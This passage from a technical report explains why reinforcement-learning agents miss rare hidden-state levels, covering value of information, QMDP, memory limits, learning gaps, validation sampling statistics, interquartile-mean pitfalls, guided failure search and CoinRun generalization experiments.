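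If the rare case makes up 0.5% of levels, always going left averages 9.45 points. That is more than inspection averages, even though the agent loses 100 points in one level out of every 200. An agent trained to maximise its mean return is therefore correct to ignore the rare case. More training, better memory or a better planner would not change its choice.

Arora, Choudhury and Scherer (2018), in *Hindsight is Only 50/50*, generalize this comparison by defining the expected value of information as the average value of the agent's situation after an observation, minus its best value before. They prove that this is never negative, since the agent can always ignore what it has seen. In the two-door task with 2% rare levels, the expected value of the information from inspecting is $10 - 7.8 = 2.2$. Inspecting reduces the reward by 1, so the net gain is 1.2. With 0.5% rare levels, the information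 is worth only 0.55, which is less than the reward lost by inspecting.

Whether the objective gives a rare state too little weight depends on what the developers want. If they care about the worst 1% of levels, they can maximise CVaR instead of the mean. For $\varepsilon$ up to 1%, always going left has a CVaR of $10 - 110\varepsilon/0.01$, so inspection is better once the rare share exceeds 1 in 11,000. With the same rewards and levels, this threshold is a hundred times lower than when maximising the mean.

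The objective can also be wrong by the developers' own standards. This happens when rare levels are less common in training than in real use, which has the same effect as a wrong prior in the epistemic POMDP. Discounting can have a similar effect. If inspection delays the prize by 20 steps and $\gamma = 0.99$, the prize is worth only 8.2 and inspecting gives 7.2, so a planner goes left even when 2% of levels are rare. That may be reasonable if time matters, but many developers choose $\gamma$ to make training stable.

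### Planners that expect uncertainty to vanish

Even with a suitable objective, an approximate planner can misjudge what information is worth. The best-known example is QMDP, an approximation that Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995) introduced in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*. QMDP has two steps:

1. Solve the task as if the agent could see the hidden state. This gives a value $Q_{\text{MDP}}(s,a)$ for each action in each state.
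2. Average those values over the current belief and take the action with the highest average:

$$a = \arg\max_a \sum_s b(s)\,Q_{\text{MDP}}(s,a).$$

QMDP's averaging accounts for the agent's current uncertainty, but the values it averages are correct only if the agent will see the hidden state from the next step onwards. An agent using QMDP therefore reduces its uncertainty only incidentally, as *Sequential Monte Carlo for Policy Optimization in Continuous POMDPs* (2025) explains.

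QMDP chooses to inspect in the two-door task, although researchers often conclude that it never gives up reward for information. It scores the left door at 7.8, the right door at −97.8 and inspection at $-1 + 10 = 9$. The choice is luck, because QMDP would add the same 10 to the score of any action that leaves the doors closed.

The error becomes clear if we add a "wait" action that carries no penalty and reveals nothing. QMDP scores waiting at 10, or 9.9 with $\gamma = 0.99$, because it treats the prize's location as known one step later. The agent therefore waits, but its belief is still 98% for left, so the scores stay the same and it keeps waiting forever. It earns 0, whereas opening the left door would have earned 7.8 on average. On a recording, this would look like planning collapse.

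QMDP cannot favour an action for being more informative than one with a smaller penalty. Arora and colleagues give an example that shows this, in which a drone has to find a car in a grid of nine cells. Flying to a neighbouring cell has a penalty of 1, while climbing has a penalty of 2 and reveals where the car is. QMDP treats an ordinary move as equally revealing, so the drone sets off without climbing. Arora and colleagues also claim that QMDP never listens in the tiger problem, but their example does not support this. In their version, the correct door gives a reward of 100, the tiger's door gives nothing and listening has a penalty of 1. Their own formula scores listening at 99 and either door at 50.

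Some QMDP variants never inspect. *Skill-informed Data-driven Haptic Nudges for High-dimensional Human Motor Learning* (2026) uses one to choose physical nudges for people learning a movement. This variant draws one state at random from the belief and takes the best action for that state. In the two-door task, an agent that knew where the prize was would have no reason to inspect, so this variant would open the left door 98% of the time and the right door 2% of the time, wherever the prize was, and average only 5.7.

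Imitation can produce the same behaviour, because an agent that copies a teacher who can see the prize gets no examples of inspection. Arora and colleagues warn about this problem in agents that imitate planners with full information. It is also one reason Zisselman's team got better results from human players who had to search because their view was restricted.

QMDP is still useful as an upper bound. An agent can do no better than one that is about to see everything, so QMDP's values are never too low (*Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs*, 2014). Exact solvers use such bounds to decide which plans to search further. *Tighter Value-Function Approximations for POMDPs* (Krale, Koops and colleagues, 2025) introduced tighter bounds that made leading solvers faster on a wide range of benchmarks, despite the extra computation.

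Planners that track future beliefs can also undervalue information when they have little planning time. POMCP, a widely used planner, estimates the value of each action by simulating many possible futures. According to *Increasing the Value of Information During Planning in Uncertain Environments* (2024), it often spends too few simulations on actions that gather information, because those actions delay the reward. The benefit of gathering information appears only in simulations where the right actions follow. The problem would disappear with unlimited planning time.

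A rare hidden state makes this even harder. If a planner simulates the two-door task from 30 states drawn from its belief, there is again a 54.5% chance that none of them has the prize on the right. If none does, opening the left door looks better than inspecting, even though the planner's belief is exactly correct.

### When memory loses the decisive cue

Suppose the agent has to inspect at the entrance and the doors are at the end of a long corridor. It now has to remember the result on the way. Let $p$ be the probability that it opens the right door after an inspection has shown the prize there. If it forgets, it opens the left door, which is the better guess. Its average return is

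$$0.98 \times 10 + 0.02\,[10p - 100(1-p)] - 1 = 6.8 + 2.2p.$$

This exceeds the 7.8 from skipping inspection only if $p$ is above about 45%. An agent with a less reliable memory does better on average if it never inspects. Its developers may then see it go straight to the left door and conclude that it plans badly, when the fault is in its memory.

Training only weakly reinforces that memory. Remembering raises the agent's reward in only 2% of levels, and only if the agent inspected first. In the other 98%, it would have gone left even without remembering.

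An agent needs more memory when its cues are noisier. In the tiger problem, when listening is 85% reliable, the agent only has to distinguish three possibilities: the growls are level, the left is one ahead, or the right is one ahead. When Kaelbling and colleagues reduced the reliability to 65%, the best policy waited until one side was five growls ahead, so the agent had to distinguish nine possibilities. They note that a problem's size alone is not enough to predict how much memory its best policy will need.

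An agent also needs more evidence to establish a rare case than to confirm a common one. If the two-door agent had only cues that were correct 85% of the time, one cue pointing right would raise the probability of the rare case from 2% to about 10%. The agent would need four such cues in a row to pass 95%. A memory that holds only the last two cues might be long enough for ordinary levels but too short for the rare ones.

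Meuleau, Kim and colleagues (2013) point out in *Solving POMDPs by Searching the Space of Finite Policies* that the best policy for a POMDP may be infinitely large. They therefore search for the best policy with a fixed number of memory states. This search is still intractable in general, but it becomes easier when the task or the policy has a simpler structure. A neural network also has a fixed size, so its designer must choose in advance how much the agent can remember. Experiments are needed to find out whether a trained network uses that capacity for the right cues.

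An agent with no memory can get stuck permanently. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* describes an agent looking for a printer in a building where different places look alike. If it always responds to the same observation with the same action, it takes infinitely many steps on average, whichever actions it has learned. The average is infinite if the agent circles forever from just one starting place, even if it finds the printer quickly from every other. Tests that leave out that starting place would not reveal the problem.

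### Errors that lead to unfamiliar histories

A planner that computes beliefs exactly can handle any history its model allows, including one that begins with a mistake. A trained network has no such guarantee, because it learns from the histories its own policy produces. As the policy improves, it makes fewer mistakes, so the network gets less training in recovering from them, as happened in Ghosh's guessing game.

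A change to the two-door task shows how this can happen when information is hidden. Suppose the wrong door leads to a side room, where the agent can limit its loss by turning back at once. If, during training, the agent always inspects and its inspections are always correct, it never enters that room. If inspections are occasionally wrong after deployment, the agent will then enter the room without having learned to turn back.

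When part of the state is hidden, the same observation can also lead to different outcomes depending on how the agent reached it. *Reinforcement Learning* explains that when an agent cannot see the full state, the probability of the next observation depends on the policy it follows. For example, an agent may learn that one kind of corridor nearly always leads to the exit. That may be true only because the agent usually arrives from the entrance. After a wrong turn, a corridor that looks the same may lead to a dead end.

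Failing to recover from mistakes lowers an agent's success rate more on longer tasks. An agent that makes the wrong choice at 1% of its decisions and can never recover would complete 95% of levels that require 5 decisions, but only 61% of those that require 50. If it could recover from nine mistakes out of ten, it would complete 95% of the long levels too. When long levels are rare, a validation set made up mostly of short ones is a poor test of recovery.

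The theoretical evidence for this cause is more indirect than for the others, and the closest result is about planners. *Heuristics for Partially Observable Stochastic Contingent Planning* (2024) examines a method that focuses its computation on states along good paths to the goal, where the paths are chosen as if the agent could see everything. The method neglects states that matter only when the agent has to gather information, because a fully informed agent would not visit them. Gathering information takes little effort in common POMDP benchmarks such as RockSample and LaserTag, so a planner could do well on them despite this weakness. Neither the paper nor the examples above measure how often trained agents fail this way.

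### The policy-class gap and the learning gap

*Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* (Idil Gözel, August 2026) measures two causes of failure separately. The policy-class gap is the difference between the best possible policy and the best one the agent can represent. The learning gap is the difference between the best policy the agent can represent and the one it learns in training.

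In the two-door task, an agent that cannot remember the inspection has a policy-class gap of $9 - 7.8 = 1.2$. If an agent can remember it but still learns to go left, the gap of 1.2 is a learning gap. This could happen because the return from inspecting is $6.8 + 2.2p$, and $p$ is near zero early in training, when the agent has not yet learned to respond to the inspection. Inspecting then lowers its return, so it may stop inspecting before it learns to use the result.

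Gözel calculates both gaps exactly for a simpler task, in which an agent has to hold a quantity $v$ near zero while a hidden quantity $z$ pushes it around. One can picture $v$ as a boat's distance from its course and $z$ as an unseen current. Their equations are

$$dv = (z + u)\,dt, \qquad dz = (-\gamma_z z - c\,v)\,dt + \text{noise},$$

where $u$ is the steering, $\gamma_z$ sets how quickly the current fades, and $c$ sets how strongly the boat's position affects it. The agent observes $v$ every 0.05 time units and pays $v^2 + u^2$ per unit of time. It has no memory and steers by the rule $u = -kv$, so it has to learn only one number, $k$.

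The best possible controller estimates the current from all past observations and has a cost of 0.1989. The best memoryless rule has $k = 1.649$ and a cost of 0.2196, so the policy-class gap is 10.4%. An agent that observes only its position can therefore do nearly as well as possible.

The learning method is actor-critic. The critic estimates future cost from the current observation, and the actor uses that estimate to adjust $k$. Here the critic estimates the cost as a constant plus $\theta v^2$. It learns by looking one step ahead, adding the cost it observes to its own estimate for the next position. Gözel shows that it settles at

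$$\theta = \frac{h(1+k^2)M^2}{M^2 - \beta X^2},$$

where $h$ is the time between observations, $\beta$ the discount per step, $M$ the average of $v^2$, and $X$ the average product of two successive values of $v$.

The estimate goes wrong because the denominator is close to zero. Once the system has settled, the current pushes the boat off course about as much as the steering brings it back, so successive positions are very similar and $X$ is almost equal to $M$. The critic has no term for the current, so it attributes the lasting deviation to $v$ itself and greatly overestimates the cost of being off course. At the best value of $k$, it gives $\theta = 16.7$ instead of the correct 1.11.

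The actor's average update is proportional to

$$2hkM - 2\beta\theta X g,$$

where $g$ is the effect of one unit of steering on the next position, roughly $h$. The first term is the extra cost of stronger steering, and the second is the saving that the critic predicts. If the total is negative, $k$ rises. Because $\theta$ is about fifteen times too large, $k$ keeps rising until the two terms balance at 24.79. The boat then stays almost exactly on course, but the agent spends so much on steering that its cost is 0.2964, which is 35% above the best memoryless rule. When the critic can see the current, the actor settles at the best $k$, so the hidden information is what causes the error.

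The remedy is to make the learner look further ahead by raising a parameter called $\lambda$, which sets how much it relies on observed costs rather than the critic's estimate. At $\lambda = 0$ the learner looks one step ahead, and near 1 it relies almost entirely on observed costs. In the exact calculation, the excess cost is nearly constant up to $\lambda = 0.95$ and almost disappears by 0.99.

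To see whether neural networks behave the same way, Gözel trained PPO agents for ten million steps, with five runs per setting. Some agents saw only the latest observation, while others saw the last 32, which contain enough information to estimate the current.

| $\lambda$ | Cost predicted for a memoryless agent | PPO, current observation | PPO, last 32 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2921 | 0.3175 | 0.3165 |
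| 0.99 | 0.2229 | 0.2338 | 0.2265 |

The PPO figures are medians. Changing $\lambda$ made a large difference, but adding past observations made very little. No setting had a median cost below 0.2196, the lowest an agent without memory can achieve, so the agents with 32 observations did not benefit from seeing past ones.

Gözel first thought that agents failed at $\lambda = 0.9$ because their exploration faded late in training. Before testing this, she recorded a prediction that agents with a fixed amount of exploration would keep the good solution. None of the five did, while four of five kept it at $\lambda = 0.99$. She acknowledges that the public code does not prove the prediction came first, but there is little reason to suspect she wrote it afterwards, because it failed so clearly.

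The exact results are narrower than the title suggests. They describe the average update, and she does not prove that training ends where that update is zero. Six runs of the simple learner that started at the best $k$ all moved away from it, but they had reached only 4.82 after 1.2 million steps. In some PPO runs with fixed exploration, $k$ rose and then fell to about zero, which the theory does not explain. The PPO evidence comes from one kind of task and one implementation. An earlier implementation, with shorter training, did show a benefit from past observations at $\lambda = 0.9$. She did not test recurrent networks, which carry memory from step to step.

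The analysis also has no separate levels and no rare cases. A learning gap of this kind would lower an agent's validation score as much as its test score, so it cannot by itself explain why the test score is lower. The analysis is more useful for diagnosing failures, because an agent that fails under partial observability may have enough memory but need a different learning rule.

One of its predictions, that the lookahead has to be long enough for the hidden influence to fade, could matter for rare levels. At $\lambda = 0.97$, the predicted excess cost is 29.6% when $\gamma_z = 1$ but only 3.9% when the current fades twice as fast. A developer who tunes $\lambda$ on common levels, where hidden influences fade quickly, might therefore choose a lookahead too short for rare levels where they last longer. Gözel has not yet tested the prediction even for separate tasks, and a single agent trained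 on a mixture of levels might behave differently.

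## What a validation set can miss

In the two-door task, a validation set of 30 levels had a 54.5% chance of containing no rare level. The same calculation works for any task. If a share $p$ of levels is of a rare kind and a developer draws $n$ levels independently, each draw misses the rare kind with probability $1-p$. The chance that all of them miss it is therefore

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}.$$

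| Share of levels of the rare kind | Chance of none in 20 levels | None in 100 | None in 1,000 | Levels needed for a 95% chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36% | 0.6% | almost 0% | 59 |
| 1% | 82% | 37% | 0.004% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 98% | 90% | 37% | 2,995 |

The last column is close to $3/p$ in every row.

Covering many rare kinds of level takes a larger validation set than covering one. If forty kinds make up 1% of levels each, a set of 100 levels will miss about fifteen of them. A developer who wants a 95% chance of including all forty needs about 665 levels. Even then, many kinds will appear only a few times, which is too few to show whether an agent usually solves them.

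### What a clean record proves

Developers rarely know $p$. What they have is a record, such as 100 levels without a failure, and they want to know how high the failure rate could still be. They can find out by looking for the rate at which a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Zero failures on 100 levels give a 95% upper bound of about 3% on the failure rate, and zero failures on 30 levels give one of about 10%. An agent with a failure rate above the bound would pass every level less than 5% of the time. This doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below the bound, because that probability would depend on which rates were plausible beforehand.

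In *Lessons from reaching level 6 in Craftax*, Cornelisse (2026) ran an untrained agent for 1,000 episodes of Craftax, a survival game with 67 achievements. Most achievements never occurred, and her plot gives them a probability of 0.0, but 1,000 episodes only show that the probability of each is probably below 0.3%. An achievement with a probability of 0.1% would occur about a thousand times in a million episodes, so an agent could come across it by luck during long training.

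The rule requires enormous tests for very rare disasters. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, imagine a car company for which one accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of accident-free driving. They say the company would have to drive at least 100 million miles to be reasonably confident that the car is worth deploying. For 95% confidence, it would need 300 million miles without an accident.

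Once an agent has failed a few times, the developer can calculate an interval instead of a one-sided bound. NVIDIA, which makes the robot benchmark RoboLab, gives the example in a blog post of a robot that succeeds in 90% of its attempts. The exact 95% interval for its true success rate runs from 80.5% to 95.9% after 70 attempts, and from 88.0% to 91.8% after 1,030.

All these figures assume independent trials drawn from the same source as the cases that matter later.

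### More levels or more episodes

The trials are not independent draws if the developer keeps reusing the same few levels. With $n$ levels and $m$ episodes on each, the variance of the average score is

$$\text{Var}(\hat J) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{level}}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{episode}}}{nm}.$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{level}}$ measures how much the agent's true success rate differs between levels, and $\sigma^2_{\text{episode}}$ measures how much its results vary between attempts at the same level. Running more episodes on the same levels shrinks only the second term.

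The earlier agent solves 98% of its attempts on common mazes and 10% on the rare 5% of mazes. If a developer tests it on 20 mazes with one episode each, its average success rate has a standard error of 5.5 percentage points. Running 50 episodes on each of those mazes reduces the error only to 4.3 points, and there is still a 36% chance that the set has no rare maze. If the developer instead runs one episode on each of 1,000 different mazes, the total number of episodes is the same, but the standard error falls to 0.8 points and the set will almost certainly include rare mazes.

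Repeated episodes on the same level help when the rare event happens within that level, like the one-in-a-thousand fall into the pit. They are also the only way to tell whether the agent is weak on a level or was unlucky.

### Averages that settle slowly

The pit example shows why long-tailed returns take far more episodes to estimate than ordinary ones. The agent's usual return was 1, but falls worth −1,000 brought its true mean down to −0.001. A developer who runs 100 episodes has a 90% chance of seeing no fall and recording an average of exactly 1. With 1,000 episodes, each fall lowers the average by about 1, so the developer has a 37% chance of recording 1 (no falls), a 37% chance of recording −0.001 (one fall), and an 18% chance of recording about −1 (two falls).

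Error bars don't reveal this problem. If a developer's sample contains no falls, all its returns are identical, so the estimated standard error is zero even though the average is at its most misleading.

Uesato and colleagues explain the problem with Hoeffding's inequality, which gives a sample size that is sufficient for any returns within a known range. If the range has width $a$, the inequality keeps the true risk from exceeding the estimate by more than $\epsilon$, with probability $1-\delta$, when

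$$n \ge \frac{a^2\ln(1/\delta)}{2\epsilon^2}.$$

For returns between 0 and 1, limiting the error to 0.05 at 95% confidence requires about 600 episodes. For the pit, whose returns span 1,001 points, the same guarantee requires about 600 million. This is a worst-case figure because the formula uses only the range. A normal approximation based on the pit's actual variance gives about 1.1 million, still far more than most developers run.

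Reporting a mean plus or minus one standard deviation can leave out failures even when they are common. *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a pendulum swing-up task on which 30% of PPO's training runs failed, with scores near zero that fell outside this range. For example, if 30% of runs score 0 and 70% score 100, the mean is 70 and the standard deviation is about 46, so the range runs from about 24 to 116. It excludes every failed run and includes scores higher than any run achieved. The paper recommends using the distance between two percentiles instead. A range from the 5th to the 95th percentile would include these failures, but it could still miss failures that occur in only 1% of runs.

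### Choosing the best of twenty checkpoints

When a developer picks the agent with the highest validation score from several, that score overestimates the agent's true performance on average, even if each agent's score is unbiased.

Suppose a developer saves twenty checkpoints during training, each with a true success rate of 80%. The developer runs each of them once on 100 levels, and their errors are independent. The standard error of each score is

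$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{100}} = 4 \text{ percentage points}.$$

If twenty checkpoints each have a true success rate of 80%, and their validation scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 4 points, the highest score will probably overstate that rate. The largest of twenty independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest-scoring checkpoint has an expected validation score of about $80 + 1.87 \times 4 = 87.5\%$. (The exact binomial calculation gives 87.2%.) Its expected score on new levels is still 80%, so the expected validation-to-test gap is about 7.5 points, even though the distribution of levels has not changed and no checkpoint has overfitted.

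| Checkpoints compared | Winner's expected score, 100 levels | 400 levels | 1,600 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 84.7% | 82.3% | 81.2% |
| 20 | 87.5% | 83.7% | 81.9% |
| 100 | 90.0% | 85.0% | 82.5% |

Four times as many levels halve the excess. Comparing more checkpoints raises it, though ever more slowly.

Real checkpoints usually differ in quality, so selecting by validation score also tends to pick a better one. If their true success rates vary around 80% with a standard deviation of 3 points, the checkpoint with the highest validation score has an expected score of 89.3% and an expected true success rate of 83.4%. That true rate is 3.4 points better than choosing at random would give, but still about 6 points below the validation score.

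Assuming independent errors is pessimistic, because developers usually run all checkpoints on the same levels. If those levels happen to be easy, every checkpoint's score rises, and this shared error does not affect which checkpoint is selected. With a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, the 7.5-point gap shrinks to about 5.3. The shared error can still make the validation average too high or too low.

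Scoring the selected agent once on fresh levels removes the selection bias from its score, but it doesn't undo a bad choice. For example, if the validation set had no rare levels, the selected agent may be one that always opens the left door.

Researchers can introduce the same bias when they compare algorithms. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) examined Atari 100k, a benchmark that gives an algorithm two to three hours of play on each of 26 video games. Most papers reported scores from the end of training, but some protocols involved taking a maximum. The difference between protocols was larger than the real difference between algorithms. The algorithm CURL had appeared to beat an older one, DER. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER by CURL's protocol, it scored far above CURL's published result, and their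 comparison of the two strongly favoured DER.

### What the interquartile mean leaves out

Agarwal and colleagues also wanted a summary that researchers could trust after only a few training runs. They trained five algorithms 100 times each on Atari 100k, then drew small groups of runs to see how much the results would vary. The usual summary, the median over games, varied so much that researchers would need 50 to 100 runs to estimate it reliably, but most papers had used three or five. A single game can distort the mean. On a larger Atari benchmark, two algorithms scored more than 50 times the human level on James Bond, and this dominated their averages.

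Their alternative is the interquartile mean (IQM). For $M$ games and $N$ training runs per game, it works as follows:

1. Average the returns of each run's evaluation episodes on each game (100 episodes in the Atari 100k study).
2. Rescale the scores so that games are comparable, for example with random play at 0 and human play at 1.
3. Pool all $M \times N$ scores and discard the lowest 25% and the highest 25%.
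4. Average the rest.

With 26 games and ten runs of each, the interquartile mean (IQM) discards the 65 lowest and 65 highest of the 260 scores and averages the rest. This removes extreme scores like those on James Bond. The IQM's confidence intervals are also much narrower than the median's, so researchers can detect a given improvement with far fewer runs. It is also more sensitive to widespread failure than the median, which would not change if an algorithm scored zero on nearly half the games.

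The IQM trims whole scores, each from one run on one game, not individual episodes. A disastrous episode lowers its run's average before trimming, and it still counts if that run's score is in the middle half. But if an algorithm collapses on a few games or in a few runs, those scores are among the lowest and are trimmed. Suppose one algorithm scores 0.9 in all 260 cases, while another scores 0.9 in 200 and 0 in the other 60. Both have an IQM of 0.9, although their means are 0.9 and 0.69.

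*SUN* (2026), a paper on exploration, reports that one version of its method collapsed in some runs on the two hardest mazes. That version ranked fifth by median but second by interquartile mean (IQM), which trimmed out the collapsed runs. The median reflected the failures because researchers usually compute it from each task's average score, which includes the failed runs.

Discarding the top and bottom quarters of results may be acceptable for comparing the typical performance of algorithms, but it is harder to defend in a study of robustness. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) tests agents on modified versions of games and scores them by interquartile mean (IQM), partly because outliers can inflate a mean. But the IQM also removes the worst quarter of results. Applied to a single policy's levels, it would drop the rare ones entirely, and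 the agent that solves only 10% of attempts on the rare 5% of mazes would score 98%.

Agarwal and colleagues recommend using the IQM alongside other measures. One is the performance profile, which plots the share of runs that score above each possible value, so a group of failures remains visible. Another is the optimality gap, the average shortfall below a target score. With a target of 1, it is 0.1 for the steady algorithm above and 0.31 for the one that collapses. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, advises adding worst-case results and CVaR when safety matters. These statistics can only describe failures that occurred in the sample, so a developer still has to find the rare ones.

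### Using weaker agents to find rare failures

Uesato and colleagues look for rare failures by choosing starting conditions on which the agent is likely to fail. They tested this on a simulated car that must not hit a wall, where they chose the shape of the track, and on a simulated humanoid that must not fall, where they chose its initial pose. After roughly 300,000 episodes of training, one humanoid agent failed about once in 110,000 episodes, so running it from random starting conditions would produce too few failures to learn from.

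Their solution is to learn from the same agent's failures earlier in training, when it was weaker:

1. Record the starting condition, the stage of training and the outcome of each training episode, leaving out the earliest part, when the agent fails all the time.
2. Train a neural network $f(x)$ to predict the probability of failure from starting condition $x$.
3. Draw many starting conditions (1,000 for the car, 10,000 for the humanoid) and run the finished agent only on the one with the highest predicted risk.
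4. Repeat with new draws until the agent fails.

| | Random testing | Guided search | Median saving in episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, episodes to first failure | 1,000 | 5 | 198-fold |
| Humanoid, episodes to first failure | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100-fold |

The episode counts are medians over five agents. The time savings were smaller because training the predictor also takes time. For the humanoid, random testing needed 77 hours on average to find a failure. Guided search needed 6 minutes plus 70 minutes of training, making it 61 times faster. For the car, it was 27 times faster. A simpler method, retrying the starting conditions that had caused failures in training, needed about 10,000 episodes for the median humanoid agent. It found no failures for one humanoid agent because that agent had learned to handle those conditions.

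Finding a failure does not tell a developer how often failures happen, because the search deliberately picks hard cases. To estimate the rate, Uesato and colleagues accept each random starting condition for testing with probability $\sqrt{f(x)}$, then give every failure a weight that corrects for the oversampling:

$$\hat p = \frac{Z}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\frac{C_t}{\sqrt{f(x_t)}}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}\left[\sqrt{f(x)}\right],$$

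where $C_t$ is 1 if the agent fails in test $t$ and 0 otherwise.

For example, suppose an agent fails in 36% of attempts on the rare 1% of levels and in 0.01% of attempts on the rest, so its overall failure rate is 0.37%. If the predictor is accurate, rare levels are accepted for testing with probability 0.6 and common ones with probability 0.01, so 38% of the tests are on rare levels. To correct for this oversampling, each failure on a rare level counts as 0.0265 of a failure, and each failure on a common level counts as 1.59. The estimate is correct on average and needs about one-fifteenth as many episodes as random testing for the same precision.

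In the experiments, estimating the rate to within a factor of three of its true value, with 95% reliability, took 750 episodes instead of 11,000 for the car, and 15,000 instead of 510,000 for the humanoid.

Guided testing also helps developers choose among checkpoints. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 humanoid checkpoints from one training process. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so a developer would have had to pick one of those 36 at random. Guided testing found a checkpoint that was more than three times as reliable as a random pick from the 36. Choosing the last checkpoint would not have been safe either, because reliability rose and fell during training.

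The main assumption is that weaker agents fail in ways related to the finished agent's failures. That held for the car and the humanoid, but neither experiment was designed to test memory, and the assumption may not hold for an agent that memorises routes through its training mazes. Memorisation can get worse as training continues, so such an agent might fail early on because it moves clumsily and later because it follows a remembered route in the wrong maze.

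The tester also has to be able to choose the starting conditions, recognise a failure and know how often each condition occurs in real use. Hidden information need not prevent this, since the tester can see the whole maze even if the agent can't. But guided search only chooses among levels that the generator can produce. If the predictor wrongly rates a dangerous kind of level as very low risk, the tests will almost never include it and the estimated failure rate will usually be too low. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside, which at most doubles the amount of testing.

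How well targeted testing works depends heavily on the predictor. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (2026) directs tests towards the situations that most affect CVaR. In one experiment, language models answered financial questions using a calculator whose result was occasionally 100 times too large. For one model, knowing exactly where to test would have cut the squared error to about 1% of that of uniform testing. But when the method had to learn where to test from a small pilot sample, its squared error could be 7 to 29 times that of a variant guided by the mean.

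### Benchmarks and the problems they stand for

Even a thorough test covers only the levels or games that somebody chose to include. Vinitsky (2026), in *RL is bottlenecked by evaluation, not algorithms*, uses this to explain why researchers still rely on variants of PPO a decade after its invention. In his view, every paper on a new algorithm makes a claim about generalization, explicitly or implicitly. Readers want to know whether the improvement will carry over from old Atari games, where nobody needs a better score, to a "hidden challenge problem" that nobody has specified. A benchmark result gives them little reason to believe it will, so they keep using PPO, which has already worked in games, robotics and language models.

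The sampling problem also applies to whole tasks. The $3/n$ rule works only if the trials are random draws from the cases that matter. Benchmarks are not random draws from future problems, so success on fifty of them does not bound the share of future problems where an algorithm will fail. *Can we hop in general?* (2024) raised a similar doubt about Hopper, a popular simulated robot.

Nobody seems to have published a reply to Vinitsky yet, but some other results support his concern. *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms* (2026) finds that algorithms can rank differently with little training data than with plenty. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, report that language models trained by reinforcement learning can score almost the same on training and held-out questions and still fail when the distribution changes.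 Neither result shows that poor evaluation has kept PPO in use, and PPO may also have survived because it is hard to beat.

Vinitsky proposes testing algorithms on a very large number of benchmarks and keeping the changes that improve on the best earlier results. However, *Position* (2024), a paper on the limits of benchmarking, had already calculated that rigorous comparisons will often require too much computation, and argued for adding other kinds of experiment. Vinitsky accepts that even 50 training runs may be too few, and hopes that faster simulators such as PufferLib will make large tests practical. He also concedes that more benchmarks would still only stand in for the problems people care about.

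Developers with a single task are better off, because they can say what they want the agent to do and may be able to generate levels for that task. If their simulator were fast enough to run a million fresh levels and the agent failed none of them, the upper bound on its failure rate would be about three in a million for the kinds of level the simulator generates.

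## Experiments with unseen levels and rare training tasks

Researchers can also use a level generator to create the failures they want to study. They either train an agent on a fixed number of levels and test it on new ones, or include every task in training but make some very rare.

### CoinRun

Before 2018, most researchers trained and tested their agents on the same games. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) introduced the platform game CoinRun in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* to separate training levels from test levels. Bertran's team later used the same game. The character starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right, and touching an obstacle ends the episode.

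Each agent trained for 256 million steps on a fixed set of between 100 and 16,000 levels, except one, which had an unlimited supply. Every agent then played 10,000 episodes on new levels. One repeat of the experiment used a deeper network, and another used a maze game in which the agent has a memory and sees only the 9 × 9 patch of cells around it. The table gives the percentage of levels solved in training and on new levels.

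| Training levels | CoinRun, three-layer network | CoinRun, deeper network | Mazes, deeper network with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 97.9 / 70.5 | 99.2 / 80.3 | not tested |
| 1,000 | 95.7 / 72.5 | 97.7 / 84.8 | 92.1 / 68.1 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 / 78.4 | 97.7 / 95.9 | 92.9 / 77.8 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 / 87.6 | 98.0 / 97.8 | 99.2 / 87.5 |
| 64,000 | not tested | not tested | 98.6 / 97.7 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 / 90.0 | 98.1 / 98.3 | 98.8 / 99.4 |

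After training on 500 levels, the deeper network scored 19 points lower on new levels than on the training levels. The sampling error on 10,000 episodes is about 0.4 points, so chance cannot explain the drop. In CoinRun, the gap fell below 2 points with 4,000 training levels, but in the mazes it was still almost 12 points with 16,000. Hidden information may be part of the reason the gap was larger in the mazes, but the two games differ in too many other ways for this comparison to show it.

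The agents had plenty of opportunity to memorise their training levels. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning*, gives an average episode length of 100 steps. At that length, an agent with 100 training levels would have played each one about 26,000 times, and an agent with 16,000 levels about 160 times.

Cobbe and colleagues then tried to shrink the gap at 500 levels with regularisation, a family of techniques that discourage a network from fitting its training data too closely:

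- A penalty on large network weights reduced the gap noticeably. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, had a smaller effect.
- Covering random rectangles of the image with random colours improved scores on new levels, as did batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers.
- Making the agent's actions more random during training helped more than any of these.

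Combining the weight penalty, the coloured rectangles and batch normalisation worked only slightly better than using just one of them. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that all three address similar causes of overfitting.

They chose the best strength for each technique from curves of training and test scores, so the test levels in effect also served as validation levels. This probably biased the results very little, because each score came from 10,000 episodes. But because the same levels served both purposes, the experiment measures the gap between training and test scores and provides almost no evidence about a gap between validation and test scores. The new levels came from the same generator as the training levels, so a developer who validated on a few hundred more of them would have seen a 19-point drop in advance.

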